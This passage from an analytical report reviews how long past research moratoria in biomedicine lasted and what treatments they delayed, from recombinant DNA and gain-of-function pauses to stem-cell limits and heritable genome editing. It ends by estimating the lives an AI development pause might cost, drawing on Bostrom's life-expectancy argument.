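| Insulin | October 1982 | Insulin from pigs and cattle | A supply that did not depend on slaughterhouses |
| Growth hormone | October 1985 | Hormone from the pituitary glands of corpses | No risk of a fatal brain infection, and far more of the hormone |
| Interferon alpha | June 1986 | Tiny amounts from human blood cells | A treatment for a rare leukemia, and later for hepatitis |
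| Hepatitis B vaccine | July 1986 | A vaccine made from infected people's blood plasma | Enough vaccine for whole populations |

Human insulin made in bacteria changed less for patients than the publicity of the 1970s suggested. People with diabetes had been injecting animal insulin since the 1920s, and trials found that it controlled blood sugar about as well as the human version. Some patients who had reacted badly to animal insulin did better on human insulin. In the longer term, patients gained because drug companies could now alter the hormone, and they later produced versions that act faster or last longer.

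Recombinant growth hormone was a clearer improvement. In 1985 American officials stopped distributing growth hormone taken from corpses because some young recipients were dying of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, an incurable brain disease. The recombinant version arrived a few months later.

The hepatitis B vaccine made in yeast probably did the most good. The earlier vaccine, made from plasma, worked well, but plasma was scarce and many people wrongly feared that the vaccine could give them AIDS. Manufacturers could make the yeast vaccine in almost any quantity, which helped countries vaccinate every infant. Scientists lobbying Congress in the late 1970s had correctly predicted advances with vaccines.

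Interferon fell furthest short of its publicity. Around 1980 many people hoped it would be a general cure for cancer, but regulators first approved it for hairy cell leukemia, a rare disease. Somatostatin, the hormone that had impressed people at the 1977 Senate hearings, breaks down in the blood within minutes, so doctors instead use longer-lasting versions, which chemists can make without bacteria.

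The May 1974 press release had also suggested that scientists might correct hereditary defects. US regulators didn't approve the first gene therapy for an inherited disease, a form of blindness, until December 2017. Participants at Asilomar had talked about crops that make their own fertilizer, but farmers still can't buy wheat or corn that does.

### What the MERS mice and the bird-flu experiments contributed

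By 2016 Ralph Baric's laboratory, one of those that had protested against the pause, had a strain of MERS that caused severe lung disease in genetically modified mice. Researchers used such mice to test treatments:

- In January 2020 Baric's team and the drug company Gilead reported that the antiviral remdesivir reduced lung damage in mice with MERS. It became the first drug that US regulators approved for Covid-19. In the main American trial it cut the typical recovery time in hospital from 15 days to 10, though a larger international trial found little or no effect on deaths.
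- Molnupiravir, an antiviral pill, also protected mice from MERS before doctors gave it to people with Covid-19.
- Scientists at the NIH, Moderna and Baric's university found that an mRNA vaccine against MERS protected mice from a lethal dose. The vaccine used a stabilized form of the virus's spike protein, and Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine uses the same kind of stabilized spike.

The mice's contribution is harder to judge. Scientists had worked out how to stabilize the spike by studying the protein's structure, work that the pause did not restrict. Moderna's first human trial began in March 2020, about two months after the new virus's genetic sequence became public, and the company would probably have run it even without the MERS results. The mice gave scientists more reason to trust the design, which is useful in an emergency. MERS patients, who were the reason for the exceptions, still appear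 to have no approved vaccine or drug.

The contested bird-flu experiments contributed less to medicine. They identified mutations that helped H5N1 spread between ferrets, and public-health agencies added these to the lists they use to assess new strains. No drug or vaccine appears to have come directly from the work.

Researchers have since answered some of the same questions with safer methods. In December 2024 American researchers reported that a single mutation could help the H5N1 strain then infecting dairy cattle attach to human cells. The two ferret teams had used the same mutation, but the 2024 researchers tested only the virus's surface protein, without making a live virus. Their method can't show whether the altered virus would spread through the air, so it replaces only part of what the ferret experiments did. This is close to what Gryphon predicted in its 2016 assessment.

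### Fetal-tissue transplants in controlled trials

Several groups of surgeons reported lasting improvement in people with Parkinson's disease after fetal-tissue transplants, according to *Persistent dyskinesias in patients with fetal tissue transplantation for Parkinson disease*. But these patients knew they had received the transplant, and Parkinson's symptoms respond unusually strongly to expectation. Expecting to improve makes the brain release dopamine, which these patients lack. *Placebo Effects in Neurological Diseases* reports that about 16% of patients across multiple studies improve substantially on a placebo, and that the placebo response is stronger for more invasive procedures.

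A fair test therefore needed sham surgery, in which surgeons drill into the skulls of some patients but implant nothing. Sham surgery exposes volunteers to an operation that can't help them, and *The Ethics of Sham Surgery in Parkinson's Disease* traces much of the ethical debate about it to Parkinson's trials.

Two teams ran such trials with NIH money after the funding moratorium ended in 1993. The first, which published its results in 2001, randomly assigned 20 patients to a transplant and 20 to a sham operation. A year later, the transplant patients rated their condition no better than the sham patients did. Transplant patients aged 60 or under did move better in tests before their morning medication. But about 15% of the people who eventually received transplants developed uncontrollable movements that continued even after doctors reduced their drugs.

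The second trial, published in 2003, followed 34 patients for two years and found no significant overall benefit. Thirteen of the 23 transplant patients had involuntary movements even when off their medication.

Press reports in 2001 were too harsh in calling the first trial's results "disastrous". The researchers who ran the trial continued to argue that the treatment worked, and it was the only controlled trial to show a significant improvement on objective measures. Autopsies also showed that transplanted cells could survive and connect with the surrounding brain tissue. But these results fell far short of the treatment that President Clinton had implied was waiting when he lifted the moratorium.

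The moratorium therefore mainly delayed reliable evidence that the operation worked poorly. Meanwhile, private teams kept operating without control groups, and their patients took the risks without anyone learning much.

### Stem-cell treatments by late 2026

Embryonic and induced stem cells can supply the same kinds of replacement tissue in a much more uniform form. Three treatments are furthest along for the two diseases that politicians mentioned most:

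| Treatment | Source of cells | Disease | Early trial | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimislecel | Embryonic | Type 1 diabetes | 14 patients, no control group | 10 of 12 patients on the full dose needed no insulin after a year | Late-stage trial |
| Bemdaneprocel | Embryonic | Parkinson's disease | 12 patients, no control group | Cells survived, and movement improved | Late-stage trial against sham surgery |
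| Amchepry | Induced | Parkinson's disease | 7 patients, no control group | 4 of the 6 assessed moved better without medication after two years | Conditional approval in Japan |

The diabetes result is the most convincing, because a placebo does not restore insulin production in people who have none. All 12 patients on the full dose also avoided severe low blood sugar and kept their average blood sugar within the target range. *The Top 12 Most Impactful Papers in Clinical Transplantation in 2025* calls this the first evidence that tissue from stem cells can replace an organ's function, but notes that the figures come from an unplanned interim analysis.

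According to the same article, the outcomes resemble those of existing transplants of insulin-producing cells from dead donors. The advance is therefore mainly in supply, as it was with bacterial insulin. Donor cells are very scarce, but a laboratory can keep growing new ones. Patients still need drugs to stop their immune systems from destroying the cells, so the treatment makes sense only for people whose diabetes is unusually dangerous.

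Two participants died during the trial. *The translational journey of human pluripotent stem cells* (Thamodaran et al., 2026) links the deaths to the risks of suppressing the immune system. That fits one death, from a fungal infection, but the trial's investigators attributed the other to dementia that had begun before the treatment.

Vertex began testing its therapy zimislecel in March 2021 and announced the late-stage trial in November 2024, according to *Stem Cell-Derived Beta-Cell Therapies*. The company planned to apply for approval in 2026, according to *Differentiation of Human Pluripotent Cells into Pancreatic Beta Cells for Disease Modeling*, but no regulator appeared to have approved the therapy by early December.

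An earlier attempt with embryonic cells ran into two problems that looser rules on stem-cell lines would not have solved, because the company, ViaCyte, already had plenty of cells. ViaCyte first put immature cells in small devices under the skin to protect them from the immune system, but scar tissue formed around the devices and kept out the blood vessels that the cells needed. It then tried an open device that let blood vessels in. *Pancreatic tissue engineering* reports that 6 of 17 patients began to produce some insulin, but none could stop injecting it.

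Amchepry is the first stem-cell treatment for Parkinson's disease to win approval anywhere. Surgeons implant millions of cells from healthy donors, according to El Comercio's *Japón inicia un pionero tratamiento de Parkinson con células madre* (2026). The first patient treated since the approval, a woman in her fifties, had the operation at Kyoto University Hospital in early October 2026 and had returned to work by the end of the month, according to News On Japan's *First Parkinson's Patient Receives iPS Cell Treatment at Kyoto University Hospital*.

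That approval is conditional and limited. Jackon (2026), in *Japan grants conditional, limited approval to a stem cell-based therapy for Parkinson’s*, explains that only eligible patients within the Japanese health system can receive the treatment. To win full approval, the manufacturer must confirm within seven years that it is safe and effective. Given the fetal-tissue trials, improvement in four patients without a sham group is weak evidence. The bemdaneprocel trial should better test whether replacing the lost cells works.

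The first approved cell treatment for Parkinson's disease was made without embryos, as opponents of embryo research can fairly point out. But it was approved first partly because Japan allows conditional approval after a small uncontrolled trial. Treatments made from embryonic stem cells are going through larger trials before they reach the market.

Treatments for spinal injuries, the subject of John Edwards's promise in 2004, have progressed much less. In October 2010, Geron began the first trial of embryonic stem cells in people with such injuries. The company stopped the trial after a year to save money, having treated only a handful of patients, none of whom walked again as a result. Other companies have since reported some recovery of arm and hand movement in trials that also lacked control groups.

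### How far the 2001 limits slowed American research

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measures how George W. Bush's funding limits affected research on human embryonic stem cells. It counts the later papers that cited 16 founding papers in the field to estimate how much scientists were building on those discoveries.

A simple count would have been misleading, because American science was losing ground to other countries in many fields. So Furman and colleagues used a second field for comparison. RNA interference, a way of switching off genes, also took off after a discovery in 1998, and no special funding policy restricted it. Their method had three steps:

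1. For embryonic stem cells, compare the number of citing papers from American authors with the number from authors elsewhere, before and after 2001.
2. Make the same comparison for RNA interference.
3. Treat any extra American decline in stem-cell research as the effect of the policy.

They estimated that American output was 35% to 40% below the expected level over the whole period. The shortfall was about 51% in 2001 and 59% in 2002 and 2003, then shrank to 29% for 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

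The drop in 2001 came too early for the policy itself to explain most of it. Bush announced the limits in August, and research in this field typically took six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues think scientists had already held back after the 2000 presidential election because they did not know what the new president would do. If so, some of the damage came from the threat of a restriction.

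Scientists with money and connections recovered first. At the 25 top-ranked American universities, output fell by about a third on average and returned almost to normal after 2003. At other American institutions, it fell by 46% and did not fully recover during the study period. Harvard, for example, had raised about $50 million from donors for its stem-cell institute by 2006. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001. State programs can't explain why the recovery began in 2004, because the first state research grants, from New Jersey, came in December 2005.

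These estimates have several weaknesses as a measure of lost treatments. A paper that cites an important discovery may contribute nothing to a cure. The method also misses research that starts in a new direction. When Furman and colleagues used other kinds of stem-cell research for comparison, they found a clear American decline only in 2002 and 2003. They suspect that some scientists had switched to adult or animal stem cells, in which case part of the "lost" work continued in another form.

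The shortfall is relative to what scientists would probably have done under looser rules. The government had funded no research on human embryonic stem cells before Bush's policy, so the policy may have helped compared with no federal funding.

The yearly figures still give a rough estimate of the delay. If expected output had been the same every year, American laboratories lost 0.51 years of work in 2001, 1.18 in 2002–2003 and 1.16 in 2004–2007, a total of just under three years of work over seven years. American authors wrote about half of the field's papers before the limits, so if laboratories elsewhere carried on as usual, the world lost about a year and a half of research. The limits lasted more than seven and a half years.

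### Why the delay differs from the length of the halt

Suppose scientists are developing a treatment that will save 10,000 lives a year. They need a better supply of cells, which will take three years to create. They also need a method for turning cells into working tissue, which will take eight years, but they can develop it using older cells. Once they have both, they need seven years for trials and building a factory. Without a restriction, the treatment arrives in year 15.

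Now suppose that the government imposes a four-year halt at the start. The cost depends on what the halt covers:

| What the four-year halt stops | When trials can begin | Delay to the treatment | Additional deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the creation of new cells | Year 8 | None | None |
| All laboratory work, in a country that does half of the world's research | Year 10 | 2 years | 20,000 |
| All laboratory work everywhere | Year 12 | 4 years | 40,000 |
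| All laboratory work everywhere, and teams need another year to re-form | Year 13 | 5 years | 50,000 |

In the first row, scientists finish the new cells in year 7 instead of year 3. But they could not have started trials before year 8 anyway, because they were still working on the method. A halt on creating the cells therefore delays trials only if it lasts more than five years.

A halt can also delay research for longer than the halt itself lasts, as in the last row. That probably happened to the gain-of-function studies that never received exceptions.

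The figures assume that the treatment works and that no other treatment could replace it. If an equally good treatment from a different line of research would arrive in year 16, the halt can delay patients' access by at most one year, however long it lasts.

The real restrictions mostly resembled those in the first two rows. The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted seven months and did not forbid copying the insulin gene. Scientists in 1974 also lacked quick ways to read DNA or build a gene from chemicals, and insulin depended on such methods. Bacteria first made human insulin in September 1978, and producing the drug in quantity, testing it and getting it approved took another four years. The moratorium probably delayed insulin by a few months at most. The stricter rules that followed may have delayed it longer, though they still allowed scientists to use a gene built from chemicals.

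The halt on the MERS mouse research lasted about two months. The mouse models were ready more than three years before Covid-19 appeared, so any delay no longer mattered by the time scientists needed them for the new disease.

The fetal-tissue moratorium lasted almost five years, but the controlled trials still finished by 2003. Scientists could not reliably make the right kind of brain cell from embryonic stem cells until about 2011, so the moratorium is unlikely to have delayed the stem-cell treatments that built on those trials.

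Whether the stem-cell limits delayed treatments is harder to judge. Bemdaneprocel comes from one of the lines that James Thomson's team made in 1998, which Bush's policy allowed scientists to study with federal money. Zimislecel uses a method from the Harvard laboratory that had made 17 new lines with private funding by 2004. The laboratory published the method in 2014, five years after Obama lifted the limits, and the first trial began seven years later. In 2009, neither treatment was being held up by a lack of permission to use a particular cell line. But if more laboratories had worked on the problem, they might have found the methods sooner, and the estimate of a year and a half is a reasonable guess at how much sooner. It could be too low if the American researchers kept out of the field by the limits would have made the crucial discoveries.

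Growth hormone shows that even a short delay can be deadly if patients are using a dangerous treatment in the meantime. More than 100 people in France died of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease after treatment with growth hormone taken from corpses, and nearly all of them had received it between late 1983 and mid-1985. Most of them would probably have lived if the recombinant hormone had reached French patients two years earlier. The moratorium of 1974–75 can't explain a two-year delay. But the rules on copying mammalian genes were strict until 1979, when scientists first made human growth hormone in bacteria, and lighter rules might have made the drug available some months sooner. The people setting those rules in 1976 could not have known that the existing treatment would become so dangerous.

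## What made some restrictions last longer than others?

The longest restrictions rested on moral objections, and people who shared those objections were able to block changes. Halts over laboratory safety usually ended sooner, once scientists or officials had written rules to replace them. Promises of cures led to exceptions more often than to an early end to a restriction. But six main cases are too few to separate these causes with confidence, and some less famous cases don't fit the pattern.

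### How long each restriction lasted

| Restriction | Start and end | Length | What replaced it | How far it had narrowed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | July 26, 1974 – February 27, 1975 | 7 months | Containment rules | Not at all |
| H5N1 bird-flu halt | January 20, 2012 – January 23, 2013 | 1 year | Stricter laboratory rules and a funding review | No known narrowing |
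| Gain-of-function funding pause | October 17, 2014 – December 19, 2017 | 3 years 2 months | Review of the riskiest projects | Exceptions for 10 of 21 projects, and rulings that other work fell outside it |
| Fetal-tissue transplant moratorium | March 22, 1988 – January 22, 1993 | 4 years 10 months | Consent rules and a ban on selling tissue | Hardly at all |
| Limits on funding stem-cell lines | August 9, 2001 – March 9, 2009 | 7 years 7 months | Ethical conditions for new lines | Not at all, though states and donors paid for work it excluded |
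| Dickey-Wicker amendment | January 26, 1996 – still in force | 30 years 10 months so far | Nothing | A 1999 legal opinion allowed funding for research on cells taken from embryos |

Congress is still renewing the Dickey-Wicker amendment. *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025), a list from ERLC, a Southern Baptist policy group that supports the amendment, shows it in both the House and Senate versions of the 2026 health spending bill. Congress has not finished the 2027 budget, so the government is running on 2026 terms until December 11, according to NACo's *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026).

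Restrictions that were narrowed did not end sooner. The gain-of-function pause narrowed a great deal and lasted three times as long as the bird-flu halt, which apparently didn't narrow at all. The Dickey-Wicker amendment lost much of its effect on stem-cell research within three years but has remained in place for decades since.

### Moral objections and the power to block a change

| Restriction | Main objection | Who imposed it | Stated end | Who could end it |
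|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Safety | Scientists | Better evidence or containment, with a meeting in early 1975 | Scientists |
| H5N1 | Safety | Scientists | 60 days | Scientists |
| Gain-of-function | Safety | Executive branch | A new policy, expected within a year | Executive branch |
| Fetal tissue | Moral | Executive branch | Answers to ten questions, later none | The president, or two-thirds of Congress |
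| Stem-cell lines | Moral | President | None | The president, or two-thirds of Congress |
| Dickey-Wicker | Moral | Congress | The end of each budget year | Majorities in Congress and the president |

The three safety halts were the shortest of the six restrictions. If the type of objection made no difference, that would still happen by chance one time in 20. But the lengths fit equally well with who imposed the restrictions. Scientists imposed the two shortest, the executive branch the next three and Congress the longest, an order that would arise by chance one time in 60. We can't tell from the six lengths which explanation is right. Both figures also overstate the evidence, because anyone who searches six cases for a pattern will probably find one.

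Two less famous halts show that moral objections in Congress don't always keep research stopped for long. Congress halted most research on living fetuses in July 1974 and gave its advisory commission four months to report. The commission finished its work, and regulations replaced the halt after 13 months. In 1985 Congress imposed a similar halt over much the same objection, pending advice from its own new bioethics committee. Cook-Deegan reports that this committee operated for only eight months and lost its funding in 1989 without having issued a report. The halt lasted until 1993.

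Elections largely determined how long the fetal-tissue moratorium and the stem-cell limits lasted. Bill Clinton ended the moratorium two days after taking office, and Barack Obama ended the stem-cell limits within seven weeks of taking office. If the Democrats had won in 1988, the moratorium might have lasted ten months. If John Kerry had won in 2004, the stem-cell limits would probably have lasted about three and a half years. Those durations would overlap with those of the safety halts. Because the objection to the research was moral, new medical evidence did not end these restrictions, and they lasted until elections changed who was in power.

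The Dickey-Wicker amendment has stayed in force through every election because a president can't lift it alone, and a fight in Congress to remove it could delay the whole budget.

Halts prompted by safety objections aren't always short either. The suspension of gain-of-function research that began in May 2025 has already lasted longer than the bird-flu halt, and a ban has since replaced the policy behind it.

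### When end conditions worked

The recombinant DNA moratorium ended on the last day of a meeting that had been scheduled in advance. The flu researchers announced a 60-day halt in 2012 but kept it for a year. The gain-of-function pause also lasted far longer than officials had estimated. Its formal end condition, which Epstein quotes, was "the adoption of a new United States government gain-of-function research policy", so the pause could last as long as officials took to write one.

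The fetal-tissue moratorium had an end condition that the advisers met within nine months, but Louis Sullivan, the health secretary, extended the moratorium anyway. An end condition therefore seems to work best when the people who control it want the research to resume, as almost everyone at Asilomar did.

### Visible patients and other routes

Researchers could get exceptions more easily when patients urgently needed help. The MERS mouse studies resumed after two months because people were dying of the disease at the time. But a visible benefit did not make the full restrictions end sooner. The campaign against the 2001 stem-cell limits had the most famous patients of the six cases and won majorities in Congress, yet those limits lasted more than twice as long as the gain-of-function pause. Congress passed the Dickey-Wicker amendment before scientists had isolated human embryonic stem cells,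 and has never repealed it despite the promise of those cells.

A restriction seems easier to keep when scientists have other ways to do the work. The federal limits on embryo research frustrated scientists less because they could still destroy embryos and make stem-cell lines with private money. During the recombinant DNA moratorium, scientists everywhere held back, so none of them could escape it by finding another sponsor, and they all had a reason to settle the rules quickly. Epstein points out that the gain-of-function pause covered every federal agency, although only the health department had funded the projects that had come before the government's biosecurity board. Scientists therefore couldn't turn to other federal agencies, the most obvious alternative source of money.

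The link between other routes and longer restrictions is only suggestive, though, because a longer restriction also gives people more time to find another route.

### Mitochondrial replacement in Britain and the United States

At about the same time, Britain and the United States considered mitochondrial replacement, a donor-egg procedure for avoiding inherited mitochondrial disease. Comparing the two countries is therefore the best way to test whether a strong medical argument is enough to end a restriction.

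In 1997 Cook-Deegan thought the United States could allow the procedure more easily than Britain, because a US advisory committee could simply change its policy. British law, as Cook-Deegan read it, appeared to bar the country's licensing authority from approving the procedure.

British officials consulted the public for years about mitochondrial replacement, and Parliament changed the law to allow it. *Mitochondrial replacement approaches* dates the approval of licensed clinical use to October 2015. By July 2025, doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births following the procedure.

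In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the technique in 2014 and found too little animal data to begin human trials, according to *Mitochondrial DNA Modification in Assisted Reproduction*. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government, later judged the technique ethically acceptable for women at high risk of passing on severe disease, but Congress had already blocked it with a rider, or attached condition, about embryos with "a heritable genetic modification". The annual law that funds the FDA has contained this rider since December 2015.

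The rider stops trials at the application stage. A clinic that wants to test a new treatment must apply to the FDA, and the trial can normally begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. The 2026 law, available from GovInfo, forbids the FDA to acknowledge an application of this kind and deems it to have "not been received", so the 30 days never start. Unlike the Dickey-Wicker amendment, the rider also stops privately funded treatment. It allows no case-by-case exceptions, because officials may not consider the application at all.

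Supporters of mitochondrial replacement have tried to narrow the rider by reinterpreting its wording. *Overcoming bioethical, legal, and hereditary barriers to mitochondrial replacement therapy* argues that the procedure doesn't modify any genome, so the rider arguably doesn't cover it. This resembles the 1999 argument that a stem cell is not an embryo, but it is weaker because the change is plainly heritable when the child is a girl. In August 2017 the FDA told John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, that it could not legally accept an application.

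Zhang had already found another route by doing part of the work in Mexico. *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law* describes how his team treated a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, one at six years old and the other at eight months. Only one of the five eggs the team treated produced an embryo with the normal number of chromosomes, and a boy was born from it in April 2016.

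The FDA's advisers discussed using only male embryos, which would have answered the objection to heritable changes because men don't pass on their mitochondria. But *Mother's Curse effects on lifespan and aging* warns that male embryos could be the riskier choice. Because mitochondria come only from mothers, natural selection is poor at removing mitochondrial mutations that harm only males, so boys may suffer more if the donor's mitochondria are a bad match for their other genes. According to the same article, only Britain and Australia expressly authorize the procedure for reproduction.

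The medical argument was equally strong in both countries, so it can't explain why they chose differently. British supporters could ask Parliament to vote on this one procedure, and a trusted authority was ready to license clinics. American supporters had to get a clause removed from a spending bill. In May 2019 a House subcommittee left the clause out of its draft, but the full committee restored it less than two weeks later. The voting procedure is probably only part of the explanation, because the countries also differ in other ways, including how much abortion divides their politics.

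### Reproductive cloning

Restrictions on cloning to produce a child have lasted partly because almost nobody can name a patient who needs the research. In 1997 Cook-Deegan found it hard to think of a compelling reason to clone a person, and suggested that the main purpose of a moratorium might be to stop "an egocentric billionaire".

Law professor Hank Greely calls cloning a "partial Asilomar" in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*. Scientists in the field almost universally denounced it, but Greely recalls no formal call for a moratorium and no meeting to define the issues. Several countries and American states passed laws against it, and the FDA claimed authority over it on grounds Greely thought were not entirely obvious. Congress never passed a general ban, partly because members disagreed about whether to ban cloning for research as well.

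Yet nobody appears to have cloned a person. A few individuals and groups outside mainstream science, including a company linked to the Raelian religious sect, said they had tried or succeeded, but they produced no convincing evidence. The technical difficulty of cloning a human probably helped prevent it, but the case still suggests that a patchwork of weak restrictions can last a long time if patients have nothing to gain from breaking them.

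### Heritable genome editing and the latest calls for a halt

American restrictions on heritable genetic changes have lasted since 1985, although the rules have changed. That year, the NIH's recombinant DNA committee said it would not "at present" consider proposals for such changes. In April 2015 Francis Collins, the NIH director, cited that statement as one of three barriers to editing embryos, along with the Dickey-Wicker amendment and the FDA's authority over clinical trials. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* notes that the government disbanded the committee in 2019 and that no public body has taken over its reviews, so the 1985 statement has no practical effect. The FDA rider still blocks clinical use. Where several restrictions overlap, supporters of the research gain little by removing one.

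Opponents of research have also used the promise of medical benefit to argue for restrictions. In 2015 Edward Lanphier and colleagues asked scientists not to edit human sperm, eggs or embryos. As Medical Brief's *'Don't edit the human germ line' call* describes, they thought the benefits too tenuous to risk a public backlash against other gene-editing treatments, which were already in trials. Lanphier ran Sangamo BioSciences, which was developing such treatments, so he had a commercial reason to want a halt. Even so, halting one use of a technology could plausibly protect cures that depend on another use.

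A promise of medical benefit then backfired by prompting a call for a moratorium. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Doctors already had safer ways to prevent the infection, and scientists widely condemned the experiment. In March 2019 a group of 18 scientists and ethicists called for governments to rule out clinical use of heritable genome editing for about five years. Reints (2019), in *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing*, reports that they did not want a permanent ban.

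Those five years would have ended in 2024. In May 2025, three gene-therapy organizations called for a ten-year global moratorium. ISCT (2025), one of the three, gave three reasons: no good evidence of safety, no ethical consensus, and few uses for heritable editing while alternative treatments advance quickly. According to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), the three groups represent biotechnology organizations and patients as well as scientists. Their members therefore include companies whose treatments compete with heritable editing. The groups repeated the call that November, after news reports about commercial efforts to make the practice seem normal (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

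The pressure grew in 2026, when Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University reported using base editing, a newer and often better method, on human embryos. Knoepfler (2026) responded in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* by calling for a temporary moratorium on heritable editing. In August, Smith and Hunt (2026) argued in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* against any use for at least ten years, putting "lack of medical need" first among their reasons. They also warned of mosaicism, in which an edit reaches only some of a child's cells.

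The claim about medical need is currently strong because doctors can usually test embryos and choose one without the harmful mutation, and can increasingly treat children after birth. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) mentions a baby with a potentially lethal disorder who received a custom-made base-editing treatment in 2025.

But the success of these treatments may eventually weaken the claim. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that patients who receive them can still pass their mutations to their children. If two people have the same recessive disease, all their embryos will normally inherit it, so testing can't identify an unaffected one. Such couples are rare, but there will be more of them if treatment lets more patients live long enough to have children. Those children might also be treatable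 after birth, so it is unclear how many couples would need heritable editing.

Other recent proposals concern who should decide. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for enforceable international rules before clinical use begins. South Africa is consulting the public after its research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its 2024 guidelines. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) lists patient advocates among those whose concerns led to the withdrawal, so patients' groups don't always push for fewer limits. In the United States, the House passed a 2027 spending bill in June that keeps the FDA rider, according to *Riders on the Storm Part 1* by Newberger, Koblitz and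 colleagues (2026).

Heritable editing also lacks the kind of containment that ended the recombinant DNA moratorium. Guttinger argues that the 1974 halt succeeded because of a two-step containment strategy, and that scientists can't transfer this strategy to human genome editing. Weakened bacteria were meant to die if they left the laboratory. Researchers can study the risks of heritable editing in cells and animals, but they can't contain the result once a child is born, because the child is meant to grow up and perhaps have children.

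### Do scientists respect a temporary halt more?

Cook-Deegan compared the scientists to racing drivers, who will "hold position for a few laps under the caution flag" but would object to a permanent speed limiter on the engine. He believed scientists would have broken the recombinant DNA rules more often if the rules had been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically doubtful.

He knew of no violations during the voluntary moratorium and two under the guidelines that followed: the insulin work in San Francisco and Martin Cline's gene therapy. A third accusation, against Charles Thomas of Harvard, turned out to concern missing paperwork. Thomas publicly called the dangers "imaginary" but still followed the safety rules.

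The lack of violations during the seven-month halt is weak evidence that its temporary nature made the difference. The guidelines had been in force for about four years when Cline treated his patients in July 1980, so there had been roughly one known violation every two years. At that rate, the chance of no violations in a given seven-month period is about 75%. Far fewer laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, which makes a clean record even less surprising.

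Scientists have also obeyed restrictions that were permanent in practice. Cook-Deegan found that the bans on federally funded embryo research had held, with one possible exception, though many researchers disagreed with them. He thought scientists respected Congress's authority and feared losing support for their other work. Private funding also made the bans easier to obey. Rules that protect research volunteers are permanent too, and Cook-Deegan found that respect for them runs "strong and deep". Whether scientists accept the reason for a limit, and how much they must give up to obey it, probably matters at least as much as whether the limit will end.

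A time limit may still help people agree to a halt. Most scientists at Asilomar wanted to use recombinant DNA, and many would probably have refused a permanent ban. But an expiry date becomes less believable each time someone asks for an extension. Researchers who heard calls to wait five years in 2019 and ten more in 2025 could reasonably wonder whether those asking will ever be satisfied, even if their safety concerns are genuine.

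Where opponents of a restriction won, they did so by persuading colleagues, officials or voters to change the policy. None of the six restrictions has ended because scientists broke it, so a restriction that scientists obey can still be politically weak.

### Limits of the comparison

Greely wrote that "with only a couple of examples to date", nobody could draw any conclusions about the effectiveness of the Asilomar process. Only a handful of halts have followed, and nearly all the evidence here is American. A country without annual spending riders, presidential vetoes or a long fight over abortion might produce a different pattern, as mitochondrial replacement suggests.

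The six cases also influenced one another, so they provide less evidence than six independent cases would. In 2015, scientists used Asilomar as the model for their call to halt embryo editing. The legal argument that opened stem-cell research to funding in 1999 resembled one that the fetal-tissue panel had made in 1988. Some people took part in more than one case. James Childress served on the fetal-tissue panel, and Cook-Deegan credits him with the phrase "will not at present entertain" in the policy on heritable changes.

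How long the restrictions lasted depends on how one counts. The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted seven months if it ended at Asilomar, but some researchers then waited much longer for approved bacteria. The three restrictions on gain-of-function research could count as a single dispute that has stopped at least some work for nearly six of the past fifteen years.

Finally, these six cases are well known because people fought over them. A halt that everyone accepted would have left fewer records, so the sample probably overstates how often people use promises of cures to oppose a moratorium. The sample also leaves out any halt that scientists or officials considered but dropped for fear of delaying a treatment. If that has happened often, the medical argument has had more influence than these cases suggest.

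## How many lives could an AI pause cost?

If advanced AI could otherwise prevent every death in the world from the day a pause began, a ten-year pause would result in about 620 million deaths. No plausible AI could do that, so the actual number would be lower, though it could still be in the tens of millions. A pause might also save lives by making a catastrophe less likely. Whether it would lead to more deaths than it prevented depends mainly on how much safer the extra time would make AI, and on how much medicine relies on the systems that the pause would stop.

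### Why the argument is stronger for AI

Opponents of earlier moratoria usually defended one treatment or one field, and researchers could often develop the same treatment in another way. But an AI pause could delay progress against every disease at once. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work, might advance research on cancer, dementia and aging together, perhaps far faster than anything else could.

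The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a detailed version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He spent much of his career warning that AI might cause human extinction, and he still takes that risk seriously. But he objects when critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. He compares it instead to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, where the patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. Waiting isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day.

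Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. His simplest calculation compares two life expectancies:

- Without superintelligence, people alive today have an average of about 40 years left. Life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30, and he rounds the difference to 40.
- With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that constant rate the average person would live another 1,400 years.

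Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. The launch raises average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, meaning *x* is below about 97%.

If AI raised average remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%. So the 97% figure depends on AI more or less abolishing aging. Curing cancer, the benefit that AI companies mention most, would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because most of the people saved would later die of something else. That gain would justify a risk of at most 7%.

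A 97% risk is the point at which the average number of remaining life-years breaks even, but Bostrom does not call that risk acceptable. People can reasonably refuse a gamble even when its average outcome is good. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

### How long would it be worth waiting?

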